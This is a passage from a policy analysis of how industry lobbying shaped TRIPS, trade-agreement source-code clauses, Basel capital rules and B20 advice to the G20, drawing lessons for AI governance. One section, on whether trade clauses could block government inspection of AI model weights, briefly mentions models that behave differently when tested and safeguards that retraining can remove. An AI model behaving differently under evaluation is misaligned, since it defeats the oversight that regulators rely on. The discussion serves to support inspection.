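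The negotiators and the WTO, which published their recollections, both have an interest in presenting the talks as a thoughtful debate. But their account is valuable on the drafting, which few outsiders saw. It also confirms more of Sell's argument than its tone suggests. Watal writes that the United States was the main force behind including intellectual property, and the book's contributors from Brazil, Argentina and Malaysia all mention American pressure on individual countries as a reason to accept multilateral rules. Carlos Correa, who led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators, is much harsher in the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025). He thinks coercion explains the outcome better than negotiation does, and that there would have been no TRIPS without the drug industry's lobbying.

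The companies had the most influence over whether the trade talks would set patent standards. The delegates had more say over the exceptions. Someone who studied only the drafting sessions from 1990 onwards would see governments bargaining with one another and could easily miss the companies' earlier influence.

### The correction at Doha

Hardly any consumer groups outside India campaigned against TRIPS while governments were negotiating it. That changed when AIDS made the price of medicines a matter of life and death. In South Africa, 39 drug companies sued over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, then dropped the case in April 2001 after a public outcry. That November, African governments led developing countries in securing the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health.

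In the declaration, WTO members agreed that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and its own rules on parallel imports. A former WTO secretariat official who helped to broker the deal stresses in an article for the South Centre (2025) that it confirmed flexibilities TRIPS already contained. It was still needed, because governments had been afraid to use rights that a powerful trading partner or a drug company might challenge. The declaration left a problem for countries with no drug factories, because TRIPS required most of the drugs made under a compulsory licence to stay in the country that issued it. Members agreed a way round this in 2003, but countries have hardly ever used it.

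The correction took seven years and came only after an epidemic and an international campaign. Even then, the United States could pursue its remaining aims in other trade negotiations. Its 2000 trade agreement with Jordan already included higher patent standards than TRIPS. Drahos and Braithwaite describe a cycle in which the United States raises standards through bilateral deals, locks them into a multilateral agreement and then returns to bilateral deals.

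### Source code becomes a trade question

Trade negotiators have since taken up the question of when a government may demand to see a company's software. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve countries signed in 2016, included a clause on source code, the instructions that programmers write. The clause bars a member from making companies from other members hand over source code, or give access to it, as a condition of selling software in its territory. It covers only mass-market software and does not apply to critical infrastructure. The other eleven countries kept the clause after the United States withdrew.

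Companies had a legitimate fear that China and other countries would use security reviews to pass their code to local competitors. American technology firms supported the clauses, but their part in the drafting is less thoroughly documented than the TRIPS campaign. The method resembled that of TRIPS, in that a question about how far regulators may look inside a product became a question about trade barriers, which trade officials then decided.

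The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) goes further, because it is not limited to mass-market software and also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But it explicitly lets regulators and courts require a company to make code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The EU's trade agreement with Britain also has exceptions, including for competition authorities and for the safety of users online.

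The United States proposed a similar ban in 2019 in talks on electronic commerce among a group of WTO members. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew support for that proposal and for US proposals on the free movement of data, saying governments needed room to debate how to regulate technology companies. Business groups protested, while unions and consumer groups welcomed the change. The text that most participants settled on in July 2024 had no source-code clause, and the United States did not endorse it.

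As of 2026, no WTO-wide rule bans governments from requiring companies to hand over source code, but many countries have accepted such a ban in regional or bilateral agreements. The second Trump administration has returned to the older American position of supporting these bans. In a trade deal signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia agreed not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. A government can abandon an agenda its companies still want, as the United States did in 2023, but the next government can quickly take it up again.

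### What such clauses could mean for inspecting AI models

These clauses don't stop a government from testing an AI model through its ordinary interface, as a customer would. An inspector can ask a model for help with a biological weapon and record the answer without seeing any code. But inspectors may also want to retrain a model to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove, or study its internal workings for signs that it behaves differently when it is being tested. For that they need the model's weights or a way to work with them on the company's computers.

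It is unclear whether the clauses cover weights. Weights are produced by training, not written by programmers, so on an ordinary reading they are not source code. The USMCA also protects algorithms, which it defines broadly as sequences of steps that solve a problem or obtain a result, but only when they are expressed in source code. A company could argue that weights are covered because they express an algorithm, but this argument seems weak given that limit. A clause that named weights alongside source code, as Business at OECD's 2026 request does, would remove the doubt.

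Under the USMCA wording, a regulator that suspected a particular model of causing harm could almost certainly demand its code. It is less clear whether a government could require every developer to submit its most capable models for inspection before release. The government could call each review a specific examination, but a company could reply that the requirement is a condition on sale, which the clause forbids. Governments could also rely on the general exceptions in trade agreements for measures necessary to protect life and health, or on the exceptions for national security. They would then have to defend a safety rule as an exception to a trade rule.

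The history of compulsory licences suggests that this burden can matter even if no government ever loses a case. Officials in a small country might drop an inspection rule because they are unsure it is legal and cannot afford a dispute with the United States. A better clause would give governments an express right to inspect AI models before and after release, with strict protection for trade secrets. Companies would lose little from such a clause unless they object to inspection itself.

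### How far the precedent applies to AI

TRIPS shows that companies can shape an intergovernmental agenda when they agree among themselves, bring a finished proposal and have a powerful government behind them. It is also a reason to look beyond the formal advisory bodies. Pratt used an official advisory committee to win over his own government, but a small private committee wrote the American side of the proposal, and the big federations in Europe and Japan had to be persuaded to support it. The B20 and Business at OECD look more like those federations. If frontier AI companies wanted to repeat the TRIPS campaign, they would probably start with a small group of their own.

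The drug and software companies that lobbied for TRIPS needed governments to adopt strong, binding rules, so they looked for a forum that could enforce them. Companies that want few binding rules on AI are already well served by the voluntary texts of the OECD and the G20, and need only keep stricter proposals from gaining support. TRIPS is therefore much better evidence of how a subject gets onto an agenda than of how one stays off. The closest parallel is the source-code clauses in trade agreements, because companies benefit from those binding rules, which restrict what regulators can ask for.

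The AI industry is also less united than the drug industry was. Drug makers with valuable patents had few reasons to disagree about whether other countries should respect those patents, while OpenAI and Anthropic have backed opposing bills on liability. The opposition is also better prepared, as safety advocates objected publicly to Anthropic's draft bill before anyone had introduced it in Congress, whereas campaigners for cheap medicines organised after TRIPS was in force. Safety advocates may find it harder to object that early to a clause in a trade agreement, because governments usually negotiate those in private and publish the text when it is finished.

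## How large banks shaped the Basel capital rules

Bank capital rules are a closer parallel than TRIPS to safety rules for AI developers because they bind the companies that lobby over them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, has issued three sets of standards since 1988 on how much capital a bank must have. Large banks won an important change in the second set, the right to calculate their requirements with their own models. Scholars disagree about how the banks won it and how often their lobbying has succeeded since.

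### Capital and risk weights

Banks fund their loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly their shareholders' money. Losses on loans reduce capital first, and a bank that runs out of capital can't repay everyone it owes. Supervisors therefore set a minimum level of capital. Banks generally want that minimum to be low because borrowing costs them less than capital does, largely thanks to tax rules and the expectation that governments will rescue big banks.

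A bank's minimum capital depends on how risky its loans are. Each loan has a risk weight, and the bank multiplies the loan by its weight before applying the requirement. Suppose a bank has lent 100 and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted loans. With a risk weight of 100%, it needs 8 of capital. If the weight falls to 50%, the loans count as only 50 and the bank needs 4. The table shows the effect on the bank's returns and safety, assuming a profit of 1 either way.

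| | Risk weight 100% | Risk weight 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted loans | 100 | 50 |
| Capital required at 8% | 8 | 4 |
| Borrowed money | 92 | 96 |
| Return on capital from a profit of 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Capital left after a loss of 5 | 3 | None, and the bank is insolvent |

If the risk weight on a loan of 100 is cut from 100% to 50%, the capital a bank must hold against it under the 8% requirement falls from 8 to 4. The same profit then gives shareholders twice the return on their capital, but a loss of 5 would wipe out the bank's capital. The bank could also keep its capital of 8 and lend 200. The 8% requirement that newspapers report stays the same, so lowering a risk weight is a discreet way to relax the rules.

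In the first set of standards, Basel I, the committee fixed the weights itself. A loan to an ordinary company had a weight of 100%, whether the company was healthy or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore charge a risky borrower more interest without holding any more capital. Banks and supervisors both had good reasons to want weights that followed risk more closely, but that left open who should estimate it.

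### How internal ratings entered Basel II

Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, reconstructed the negotiations from committee documents, interviews and letters from banks. The main lobby group was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association representing the world's largest banks. The IIF had already won a similar argument about trading losses. From 1993 it asked the committee to let banks use their own "value-at-risk" models to calculate the capital they set aside for these losses. These models estimate the most a bank is likely to lose on all but its worst days.

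In March 1995 the committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to hold a confidential "informal discussion" on regulation. Within months the committee published a 55-page framework that accepted the models, and it adopted them in 1996.

The IIF then turned to loans. In November 1997 it pressed the committee to give more recognition to banks' internal risk measurements, arguing that they tracked risk better than Basel I's fixed weights. The committee decided to replace Basel I in September 1998. By the time negotiations began, the IIF had set up a steering committee to advise on the new accord.

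The first draft of the new accord, in 1999, gave a few paragraphs to the use of banks' internal ratings, as a possibility for "some sophisticated banks". Early in 2000 the Institute of International Finance (IIF) helped publish a technical report defending banks' credit risk models, and the IIF's chairman, Sir John Bond, argued in public that the models would make banks more competitive. In mid-2000 the Basel Committee's working group on credit risk began working informally with the IIF to build internal ratings fully into the accord.

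The second draft, published in 2001, was 139 pages long and explained in detail how a large bank could use its own models to estimate the risk of its loans. Banks that could not afford such models would use a "standardised" approach, which relied on credit rating agencies' grades for borrowers. The IIF's steering committee listed banks' internal ratings among seven areas in which the regulators had already adopted its recommendations.

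According to Lall, other interested parties learned what was happening only from this draft. America's Community Bankers, an association of small banks, complained that the accord would benefit only the most complex international banks and leave the rest with an expensive set of rules. The Banking Council of South Africa feared that smaller banks could not afford the systems they would need. In 2002 five large developing countries raised similar concerns at a committee meeting, and the chairman, William McDonough of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The final accord of 2004 made few changes to the treatment of loans.

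Lall reports that, according to the committee's own impact study, required capital would fall by up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced method and rise by 1.7% for banks on the standardised method. The first figure is a maximum, so the gap between typical banks was probably narrower. But even a small difference matters because banks compete on the price of loans. In a 2006 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, three quarters of the banks expected the accord to benefit the largest banks at the expense of others.

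### Early access and sunk costs

Lall explains this result in two steps, the first of which is access. Most of the few people who understand how a global bank measures risk work for global banks. Officials who need to write rules that work in practice spend time with them, and some become friends. Peter Cooke, who chaired the committee from 1977 to 1988, was a co-founder of the IIF, and McDonough, who had spent 22 years in banking, was a close friend of Dallara's. Banks in such a network hear early what the regulators are planning and are invited to help with feasibility studies and advisory panels. They can also point out a gap in the existing rules and suggest how to fill it before anyone else knows that the subject is open for discussion.

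In the second step, the early proposal becomes hard to remove. A technical standard takes years to research and draft, and by the time outsiders comment, regulators would have to discard much of that work to accept their objections. Some of the experts who did the work may also have lobbied for the proposal originally.

Lall adds that governments can usually block an international rule late in the process, and have reason to if it harms people at home, because voters may punish them. The members of the Basel Committee don't face elections, so in Lall's view they have little reason to block such a rule.

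Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, an International Monetary Fund review of American research, help explain why smaller banks came late. Lobbying has high fixed costs and lobbyists get better with experience, so only a few big banks lobby, and they rarely stop. Igan and Lambert also argue that complicated policies favour lobbyists, who can insert narrow provisions with little public scrutiny and know more than the officials they advise.

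Lall tested the theory against the state-centred views of Drezner and Simmons. Basel II favoured large international banks wherever they were based, rather than any one country, and American legislators complained that it threatened their own small banks. Lall also doubts that banks won by threatening to move abroad, since they had few places to go. More than a hundred countries had adopted Basel I, and almost all planned to adopt Basel II.

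The theory has some support from outside banking. Lall found a similar sequence at the International Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules used by companies in many countries. Large accounting firms, mostly British and American in origin, pay for senior managers to work at the board for a year or two, and eight of its first 14 members had worked for one of these firms. When the board proposed that companies value financial instruments at market prices, European banks objected too late, and even a letter from the French president, Jacques Chirac, changed little in the draft. The European Union then left part of the standard out of its own law, but accepted a slightly modified version a year later. Governments that fail to change a draft can still refuse to adopt the rule, though they may find it hard to keep refusing.

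Regulators may have rejected the small banks' late objections on the merits, since Basel I's weights were crude and many supervisors wanted something better. The committee's treatment of value-at-risk is stronger evidence of lock-in. By early 1999, Bankers Trust, an American bank, had reported that its trading losses exceeded its model's estimate on five days in one quarter, when under the model this should happen on one day in a hundred. The International Monetary Fund had criticised such models a few months earlier for neglecting extreme events. The committee had this evidence while it was drafting Basel II, and still kept the models.

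### What archives and interviews add

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the same negotiations through extensive archives and interviews with participants. Young agrees that private lobbyists had unprecedented access to regulators, but finds that this access did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young therefore rejects the all-or-nothing view that the committee was captured.

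*Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010) compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. It found several important cases of influence, but no single condition was enough to produce it. Only a particular combination of conditions was sufficient, and Young describes that combination as highly fragile. Conflict within business strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded.

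Lall and Young disagree less than it seems, because they measured different things. Lall asked which banks benefited most from four prominent provisions in Basel II and Basel III, and large banks did in all four. Young asked how often, across many campaigns, access led to a change in the rules. A lobby can fail to get most of its requests and still get the most important one, as the IIF arguably did with internal ratings.

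Young's finding on stricter rules is also consistent with self-interest, because a large bank might welcome a demanding rule that it can meet and a smaller rival cannot. If Lall is right, the banks that gain access first should usually get the rules they want in future negotiations, but on Young's evidence, early access is a poor predictor of the outcome unless other conditions are also present.

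### Two forecasts for Basel III

After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh in September 2009 asked the Basel Committee for tougher capital rules, and it published its first proposals for Basel III that December. Staff often moved between the committee and the banks. Marc Saidenberg of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a prominent committee member during the drafting, had headed regulatory policy at the investment bank Merrill Lynch until 2008. Roger Ferguson, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, sat on the board of the Institute of International Finance (IIF).

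Banks argued that higher requirements would make loans scarcer and slow the recovery. In June 2010 the IIF forecast that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by a cumulative 3.1% by 2015 and eliminate nine million jobs. The regulators estimated the loss of output at 0.38% in their own study, about an eighth as much. The committee then raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, mostly shareholders' equity, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Lall notes that large banks had held more than twice the new minimum before the crisis, and describes the modest increase as a response to the industry's forecasts.

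The timing fits that reading, but the regulators had their own estimate and didn't need to accept the IIF's. They may have feared even a small loss of output in a weak economy. Unlike the American estimate of losses before TRIPS, the IIF's forecast could be compared with an independent public calculation, the regulators' own, so a journalist or legislator could see that the industry's figure was eight times higher and ask why.

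The forecasts also complicate Lall's view that banks did not rely on structural power. The IIF used statistics to warn that its members would lend less. This is similar to threatening to move them abroad, which the IIF did not do.

### The buffers and the wider record

Lall's comparison of 2% with 4.5% leaves out the capital buffers that Basel III added on top of the minimum. The main buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which brings the total to 7%. A bank can fall below that level without breaking the minimum, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses, so banks treat the buffer almost as a requirement. National authorities can add up to 2.5% more when credit is growing too fast, and the world's largest banks must meet an extra surcharge. Lall is right that the surcharge was far below the 7% that economists at the Federal Reserve had suggested. Even so, for 100 in loans with a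 weight of 100%, the highest-quality capital a bank needs rose from 2 to at least 7, which is hard to reconcile with Lall's judgment that Basel III left the system little safer than before the crisis.

*When Does Finance Win* (Commain, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, divides Basel III into 29 issues and compares the committee's first proposal on each with the final text, including European law where the EU had already acted. The final rules were weaker on 17 issues, stricter on two and about the same on ten. The capital buffers did not change, and the surcharge on the largest banks was weakened only slightly. But the central methods for weighing credit, market and operational risk, which affect most of a bank's balance sheet, were also weakened.

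Commain also used software to sort the written comments of 817 organisations and individuals by issue and by whether they wanted stricter or looser rules. European financial groups took a position 1,051 times and wanted looser rules in all but eight cases. They got a significant move in their direction 541 times, just over half the total.

A large lobbying coalition usually won concessions if political leaders had not committed themselves to a strict rule. On complex issues, it could win even against such a commitment if it coordinated its positions and included companies outside finance. A small coalition could also win on complex issues that politicians ignored, as long as its members coordinated or objected forcefully. Banks failed, however hard they lobbied, when the issue was simple and leaders had publicly promised to be strict.

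The G20 was unexpectedly important in these results. Its leaders did not help draft the formulas, but their public commitments, for example on derivatives, seem to have helped the committee keep to its position. The G20 had the opposite effect in 2016, when its Hangzhou declaration asked the committee to finish Basel III without significantly raising overall requirements. Commain treats such statements as background conditions but accepts that banks may have lobbied individual governments for them.

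Commain's method also can't detect anything banks achieved before the committee's first published draft, because it starts from that draft. Commain acknowledges this limit, which bears directly on agenda-setting, with a reference to Bachrach and Baratz. Internal ratings, which rely on banks' own models, are an example. In July 2009, before the first proposals, the IIF asked the committee to keep any changes within the Basel II approach, and the proposals did so. When credit unions and community banks asked in April 2010 for less reliance on these models, the committee already had a package of more than 120 pages. Commain's measure would show no change if both the proposal and the final rule kept the models.

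### The limit on internal models

The committee eventually limited the models' effect. In December 2017 it completed Basel III with an "output floor", under which a bank's risk-weighted assets, as calculated by its own models, cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standardised method. In the earlier example, a bank whose model halves the weight on its loans would have to count them as 72.5 instead of 50, and hold 5.8 of capital instead of 4. The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan, so a bank can still use a low estimate for some assets if its estimates for others are higher. Commain counts the floor as one of the two issues on which the final rules were stricter than the first proposals.

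In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) used leaked records of the positions that British, American, German, French and Japanese regulators took on Basel II and III. They found that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's largest banks opposed it. The effect was stronger when the proposal hurt those banks and their foreign competitors were indifferent to it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even in countries where small banks together had a larger share of the market. Regulators who had once worked at a large bank supported the largest banks most.

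Andreas Dombret, who headed bank supervision at Germany's central bank, called output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015. In November 2016 he said Germany wanted to use the next negotiations to preserve internal credit models and prevent an output floor. Haselmann and colleagues think German regulators changed sides to protect their largest bank. Germany failed to prevent the floor, but the committee's need for unanimity gave every member some power over its level. Haselmann and colleagues found that 11 of the 30 issues they studied had been diluted or delayed, mostly where the proposal affected some countries' banks more than others'. This proportion is lower than Commain's because of different coding and the inclusion of Basel II.

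They concede that they cannot fully separate the possible explanations, since a regulator may sincerely believe that a weakened national bank is a danger to the public. But they found that committee members defended the interests of the biggest banks in their own countries, which casts doubt on Lall's claim that members of a technical committee have little reason to block a rule for the sake of people at home.

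### Adoption in 2026

Basel standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules, which gives banks another chance to argue for changes. The EU began to apply most of the 2017 package in January 2025, but it delayed the trading rules and gave banks a long transition to the output floor. Britain postponed its version to 2027.

The United States is further behind. Its regulators proposed a version in 2023 that was stricter than the international standard, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Their new proposal, issued on 19 March 2026, would have the largest banks calculate their requirements in one way instead of two, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory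 capital framework* (2026). The agencies expect overall capital to fall modestly, according to RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

In May, Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out that the US Basel III proposal had no deadline, which made it hard for risk managers to get money for the work (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the board to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

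The American proposal would also remove internal models for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Almost thirty years after the IIF first pressed for internal ratings, the United States is preparing to stop using them for loans. This suggests that lock-in can fade, although it took a financial crisis and a very long negotiation. Large banks may not mind much, because the package would reduce their capital requirements even without the internal models that once did so.

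### Which of these conditions AI shares

The most obvious similarity between banking and AI is that few people have the relevant expertise. Lall names information technology among the fields where he expects a few insiders to have early access to rule-makers, and AI developers know things about their models that officials can't easily find out. This information gap may be smaller than it was in banking, because a government institute can test an AI model itself, while nobody outside a bank in 1999 had its records of which borrowers had defaulted.

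People also move between AI companies and government, but they don't necessarily bring the industry's preferences with them. Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI on making language models safe and was well known for taking catastrophic risk seriously. The concern from banking that does apply to AI is what Igan and Lambert call intellectual capture, in which regulators who mostly talk to the industry come to see its views as their own. They consider it hard or even impossible to measure.

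Leaders can rewrite a paragraph in a G20 declaration overnight. A technical standard for testing models, or a reporting form that dozens of companies have already built into their procedures, is harder to change, much like the 139-page draft of 2001. If Lall's theory applies to AI, early influence should be found in these documents and in specialist groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which resembles the IIF more than the B20 does.

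The main difference between Basel and AI governance is that no AI forum has a committee of regulators who write detailed rules that more than a hundred countries then adopt. The OECD and the G20 work through governments, which can object until the last day, so lock-in should be weaker there under Lall's theory. But both also need consensus, and Haselmann and colleagues saw national regulators protect their largest banks under that condition. The United States and China would have the same reason to protect their leading AI developers. Businesses are also divided over AI rules, as they were over Basel II, although the companies that only use AI have been less vocal than the small banks were.

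The closest parallel to internal ratings in AI is a rule that lets developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide which safeguards they need. As with risk weights, lenient testing could reduce what a strict rule required in practice. An equivalent of the output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards for the most capable models, whatever the developer's own tests showed. The Basel Committee took from 2004 to 2017 to agree on its floor, even with the losses of a financial crisis as evidence for one.

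## Whether G20 leaders follow the B20's recommendations

Like the large banks, the B20 has asked for lower capital requirements. In July 2025 its finance and infrastructure task force, led by the chief executive of Standard Bank, proposed easing the Basel III rules and cutting the risk weights on infrastructure investments, according to Krutham. It is hard to tell whether such requests succeed. Commain could compare the Basel Committee's first proposals with its final rules because the committee publishes both, but G20 governments negotiate in private and publish little besides the finished text. Most researchers have therefore measured uptake, the share of the B20's recommendations that later appear in G20 texts. Business groups or companies carried out or paid for nearly all of these studies.

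### Different ways to count a success

The B20 set up its first study of its own on this question during Russia's presidency. For the G20-B20 Dialogue Efficiency Task Force's *From Toronto to Saint Petersburg* (2013), academics in Moscow and Toronto examined the 262 recommendations that the B20 made at its first four summits, from 2010 to 2012. They scored a recommendation +1 if the G20 made a commitment or issued an instruction in line with it, 0 if the G20 only discussed the subject, and −1 if G20 documents did not address it. Of the 262 recommendations, 93 (35.5%) scored +1. Including the 64 that the G20 only discussed would raise the share to 60%.

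The International Chamber of Commerce used a more generous scale in its annual scorecards for the 2010 to 2016 cycles. According to *The G20's responsiveness to B20 anti-corruption recommendations 2010–2017* (Wannenwetsch, 2020), a recommendation earned one point if the G20 recognised the issue, another if it took some action, and a third point if the response adequately addressed business concerns. An issue that leaders mentioned and then dropped therefore still earned one of the three points. An advisory group of chief executives helped with the scoring, and the chamber designed the scorecards mainly to press business priorities.

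Wannenwetsch reports that the anti-corruption work scored 2.3 out of 3 for 2013, 2.75 for 2014 and 2.0 for 2016. The 2016 score counts as "fair" on the chamber's scale, although Wannenwetsch writes that the Chinese presidency suspended the G20's anti-corruption working group that year.

In 2017, the German B20 organisers scored the G20's response to their own advice. They awarded up to 50 points if the G20 shared a recommendation's goal, up to 40 if it chose the same measure, and 10 if it gave the task to the same body. Their anti-corruption advice scored 42%, which they considered the lower end of satisfactory. The G20 could score 50% by sharing all of the B20's goals without adopting any of its measures, so a score of 42% doesn't show that governments agreed to do anything business had proposed.

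### Broad requests do better than specific ones

The 2013 review broke its results down by subject. The table covers all but three small subjects, which together account for 30 recommendations.

| Subject | B20 recommendations, 2010–2012 | Led to a G20 commitment or instruction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulation | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| International monetary system | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Food security | 24 | 15 | 63% |
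| Macroeconomic policy | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Trade | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Green growth | 34 | 10 | 29% |
| Corruption | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Investment | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Employment and social issues | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| Information technology and innovation | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The B20 did best on matters the G20 was already handling. The reviewers thought it scored high on the monetary system because it had adopted the G20's own agenda. On investment, leaders found it easy to repeat old promises against protectionism, but they never took up a proposed international legal framework, even though the B20 reworded the proposal from summit to summit. On infrastructure and trade, too, the reviewers found that general recommendations fared better than specific ones. They reasoned that governments agree on broad aims more easily than on concrete commitments.

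The zero for information technology is the result most relevant to AI. The G20 had almost no digital agenda at the time, and the reviewers suggested that the B20 might not need a separate task force on innovation every year. Leaders adopted an initiative on the digital economy at Hangzhou in 2016 and welcomed AI principles in 2019. The B20's early requests may have contributed, as Krutham implies by crediting it with a key role in putting digital trade on the G20's agenda. But Krutham gives no evidence for this, and technology became much more important to governments in those years anyway. The 2013 review could not have detected delayed influence, because it compared each year's advice only with the same year's G20 documents.

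Wannenwetsch found a similar pattern in anti-corruption advice, where business had unusually good access. B20 representatives attended the G20 working group's meetings and could suggest future agenda items. The G20 adopted general statements in line with B20 advice but left the specific actions business wanted out of its plans. The clearest case is the High Level Reporting Mechanism, which lets companies raise an early alarm about corruption in a public tender. The B20 asked for it in seven cycles, and G20 participants spoke in its favour at a 2013 meeting, but it never entered the working group's action plans.

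Siemens funded Wannenwetsch's study through its integrity programme. The Basel Institute on Governance published the study and had helped develop the reporting mechanism, so it had a reason to draw attention to the omission, but anyone can check the action plans.

A few specific B20 proposals succeeded. In 2013 the working group welcomed the B20's plan for a website to help companies fight corruption together, and in 2015 it worked with the B20 on an anti-corruption toolkit for small firms. These are among the most likely examples of B20 influence, though neither involved changing a law.

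G20 members also don't always act on their commitments. The 2013 reviewers checked how far members had kept eight promises from the 2012 summit related to B20 advice. The average score was 61%, on a scale where partial compliance scores 50%. Members scored 97.5% on education and training for young people, which most governments work on in any year, and 15% on denying entry to corrupt foreign officials.

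### Krutham's ratings for 2022 to 2024

Krutham published the most recent study in October 2025 for its client, Sanlam. Sanlam had ties to the B20 through its chief executive's task force and SanlamAllianz's sponsorship, though Krutham says it worked independently.

The B20 made 118 recommendations in 2011. B20 Indonesia made 25 in 2022 and proposed 68 policy actions, and B20 India made 54 in 2023 and proposed 172 actions. Krutham grouped each year's advice into themes and rated the G20's adoption of each theme, mostly as "full" or "partial", without explaining how it distinguished the two.

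For 2022, Krutham lists twelve themes and rates them all partial, so readers can learn almost nothing from the ratings about which advice worked. One of the twelve successes is the G20's endorsement of a fund to speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, but B20 India did not propose that fund until a year later.

The 2023 table reduces 54 recommendations to five themes. Krutham gives its top rating to digital public infrastructure and to a new Global Biofuel Alliance. It rates the African Union's admission to the G20 "partial/strong", although the accompanying text lists it as fully adopted. Krutham says the B20 had asked for both the alliance and the African Union's membership, but neither request appears in the study's annex of that year's recommendations. Krutham also repeats an estimate by India's B20 secretariat that the G20 had at least partly adopted about 80% of the recommendations.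 Krutham lists the source for this estimate as a government document about a conference on crime, digital tokens and AI.

Krutham's study lists ten themes for 2024 and rates three of them full and seven partial. Elsewhere, Krutham says the G20 fully adopted 15 of 24 major proposals that year. The two figures might measure different things, but Krutham does not reconcile them.

The ratings are even less informative about AI. The 2022 recommendations in Krutham's annex don't mention it. For 2023 Krutham gives AI no separate rating, and only notes under digital infrastructure that the G20 had endorsed responsible AI in line with the B20's call for risk-based regulation. For 2024 it combines digital transformation, AI governance and data privacy into one theme and rates it partial. The B20's AI recommendation that year proposed one action, closer international collaboration on "a risk-based,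 pro-innovation approach". The partial rating could mean that the G20 partly adopted that approach, or that it adopted the advice on digital skills and ignored the rest.

Krutham tested its findings with representatives of organisations that had taken part in at least three B20 cycles, and they broadly agreed that the process produces results. The sample therefore excluded companies that had tried the B20 once and decided it was not worth their time.

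### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

The share of B20 recommendations that appear in the leaders' declaration can overstate the B20's influence. Suppose the B20 makes 50 recommendations and 30 appear in the declaration, which the B20 could report as a 60% success rate. If the presidency had already included 20 of those 30 in its priorities, and other engagement groups had asked for another five, only five recommendations, or 10% of the original 50, might reflect distinct B20 influence. Even some of those five might have come from an OECD paper or a single determined government.

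Business influence could also exceed 10%. Business may have persuaded the presidency to choose some of its 20 priorities, or its support may have helped a minister defend one against a sceptical colleague. The example shows only that a 60% match rate could reflect a great deal of influence or almost none.

Some B20 recommendations overlap with the host government's priorities or those of other engagement groups. In 2024 Krutham rated the B20's call for inclusive growth to fight hunger and poverty as fully adopted, citing the new Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty. President Lula's government had made hunger a theme of its G20 presidency and launched the alliance itself, yet Krutham lists the alliance among the B20's initiatives. Krutham also rated gender equality as fully adopted that year, although the G20 has a women's engagement group whose purpose is to advocate for it.

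In 2014 the B20 asked the G20 to endorse principles, already published by the G8, for revealing who really owns a company. G20 leaders went further than the B20 had asked, and Wannenwetsch thinks this partly explains why the Australian cycle received such a high score. The scorecard recorded a success for business advice even though governments had written the original principles.

The 2013 reviewers limited their comparison to a single year partly because "too many variables" affect G20 decisions for them to assume that a recommendation had influence across several presidencies. The same variables also affect decisions within a single year. For example, the reviewers doubted that the B20 had influenced the G20's statements on fossil fuel subsidies, because leaders had been discussing the subsidies long before business made any recommendation.

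Critics of the B20, like its supporters, have inferred influence from overlap. *Corporate Influence on the G20*, a 2017 paper by Martens for the campaign group Global Policy Forum and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, compared business recommendations with the 2016 leaders' communiqué and found a large overlap in positions and language. Martens concedes that the cause is unclear. The B20 might have persuaded the G20 directly, national business groups might have lobbied their own governments, companies might have changed the terms of debate over many years, or governments might simply have agreed with business. Martens still concludes that the overlap shows a high degree of direct or indirect corporate influence, which doesn't follow if governments simply agreed.

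The B20 can also raise its match rate without gaining influence. Wannenwetsch and Krutham both find that recommendations do better when they match the G20's existing priorities, and both encourage the B20 to write them that way. This is sensible advice for a group that wants governments to listen, and it may give business more say over details. But if the B20 followed it consistently, its match rate would rise while it introduced fewer subjects of its own. The 2013 reviewers were more cautious, warning that repeating what the G20 already plans to do adds little.

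### How other engagement groups compare

None of these scoring exercises applied the same test to the labour, civil society or think tank groups, so it is impossible to say whether a B20 match rate of 35% is high. If the union group's recommendations matched the same declarations equally often, the B20's rate would reflect the number of subjects a G20 declaration covers more than the power of business.

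The survey of G20 members ranked the B20 above the think tanks and the unions, but it measured how useful governments found each group, not whether they followed its recommendations. Martens argues that business has had much better access to G20 decision-makers than unions and civil society have, but the anti-corruption record shows that a group with good access can still fail to get specific requests met.

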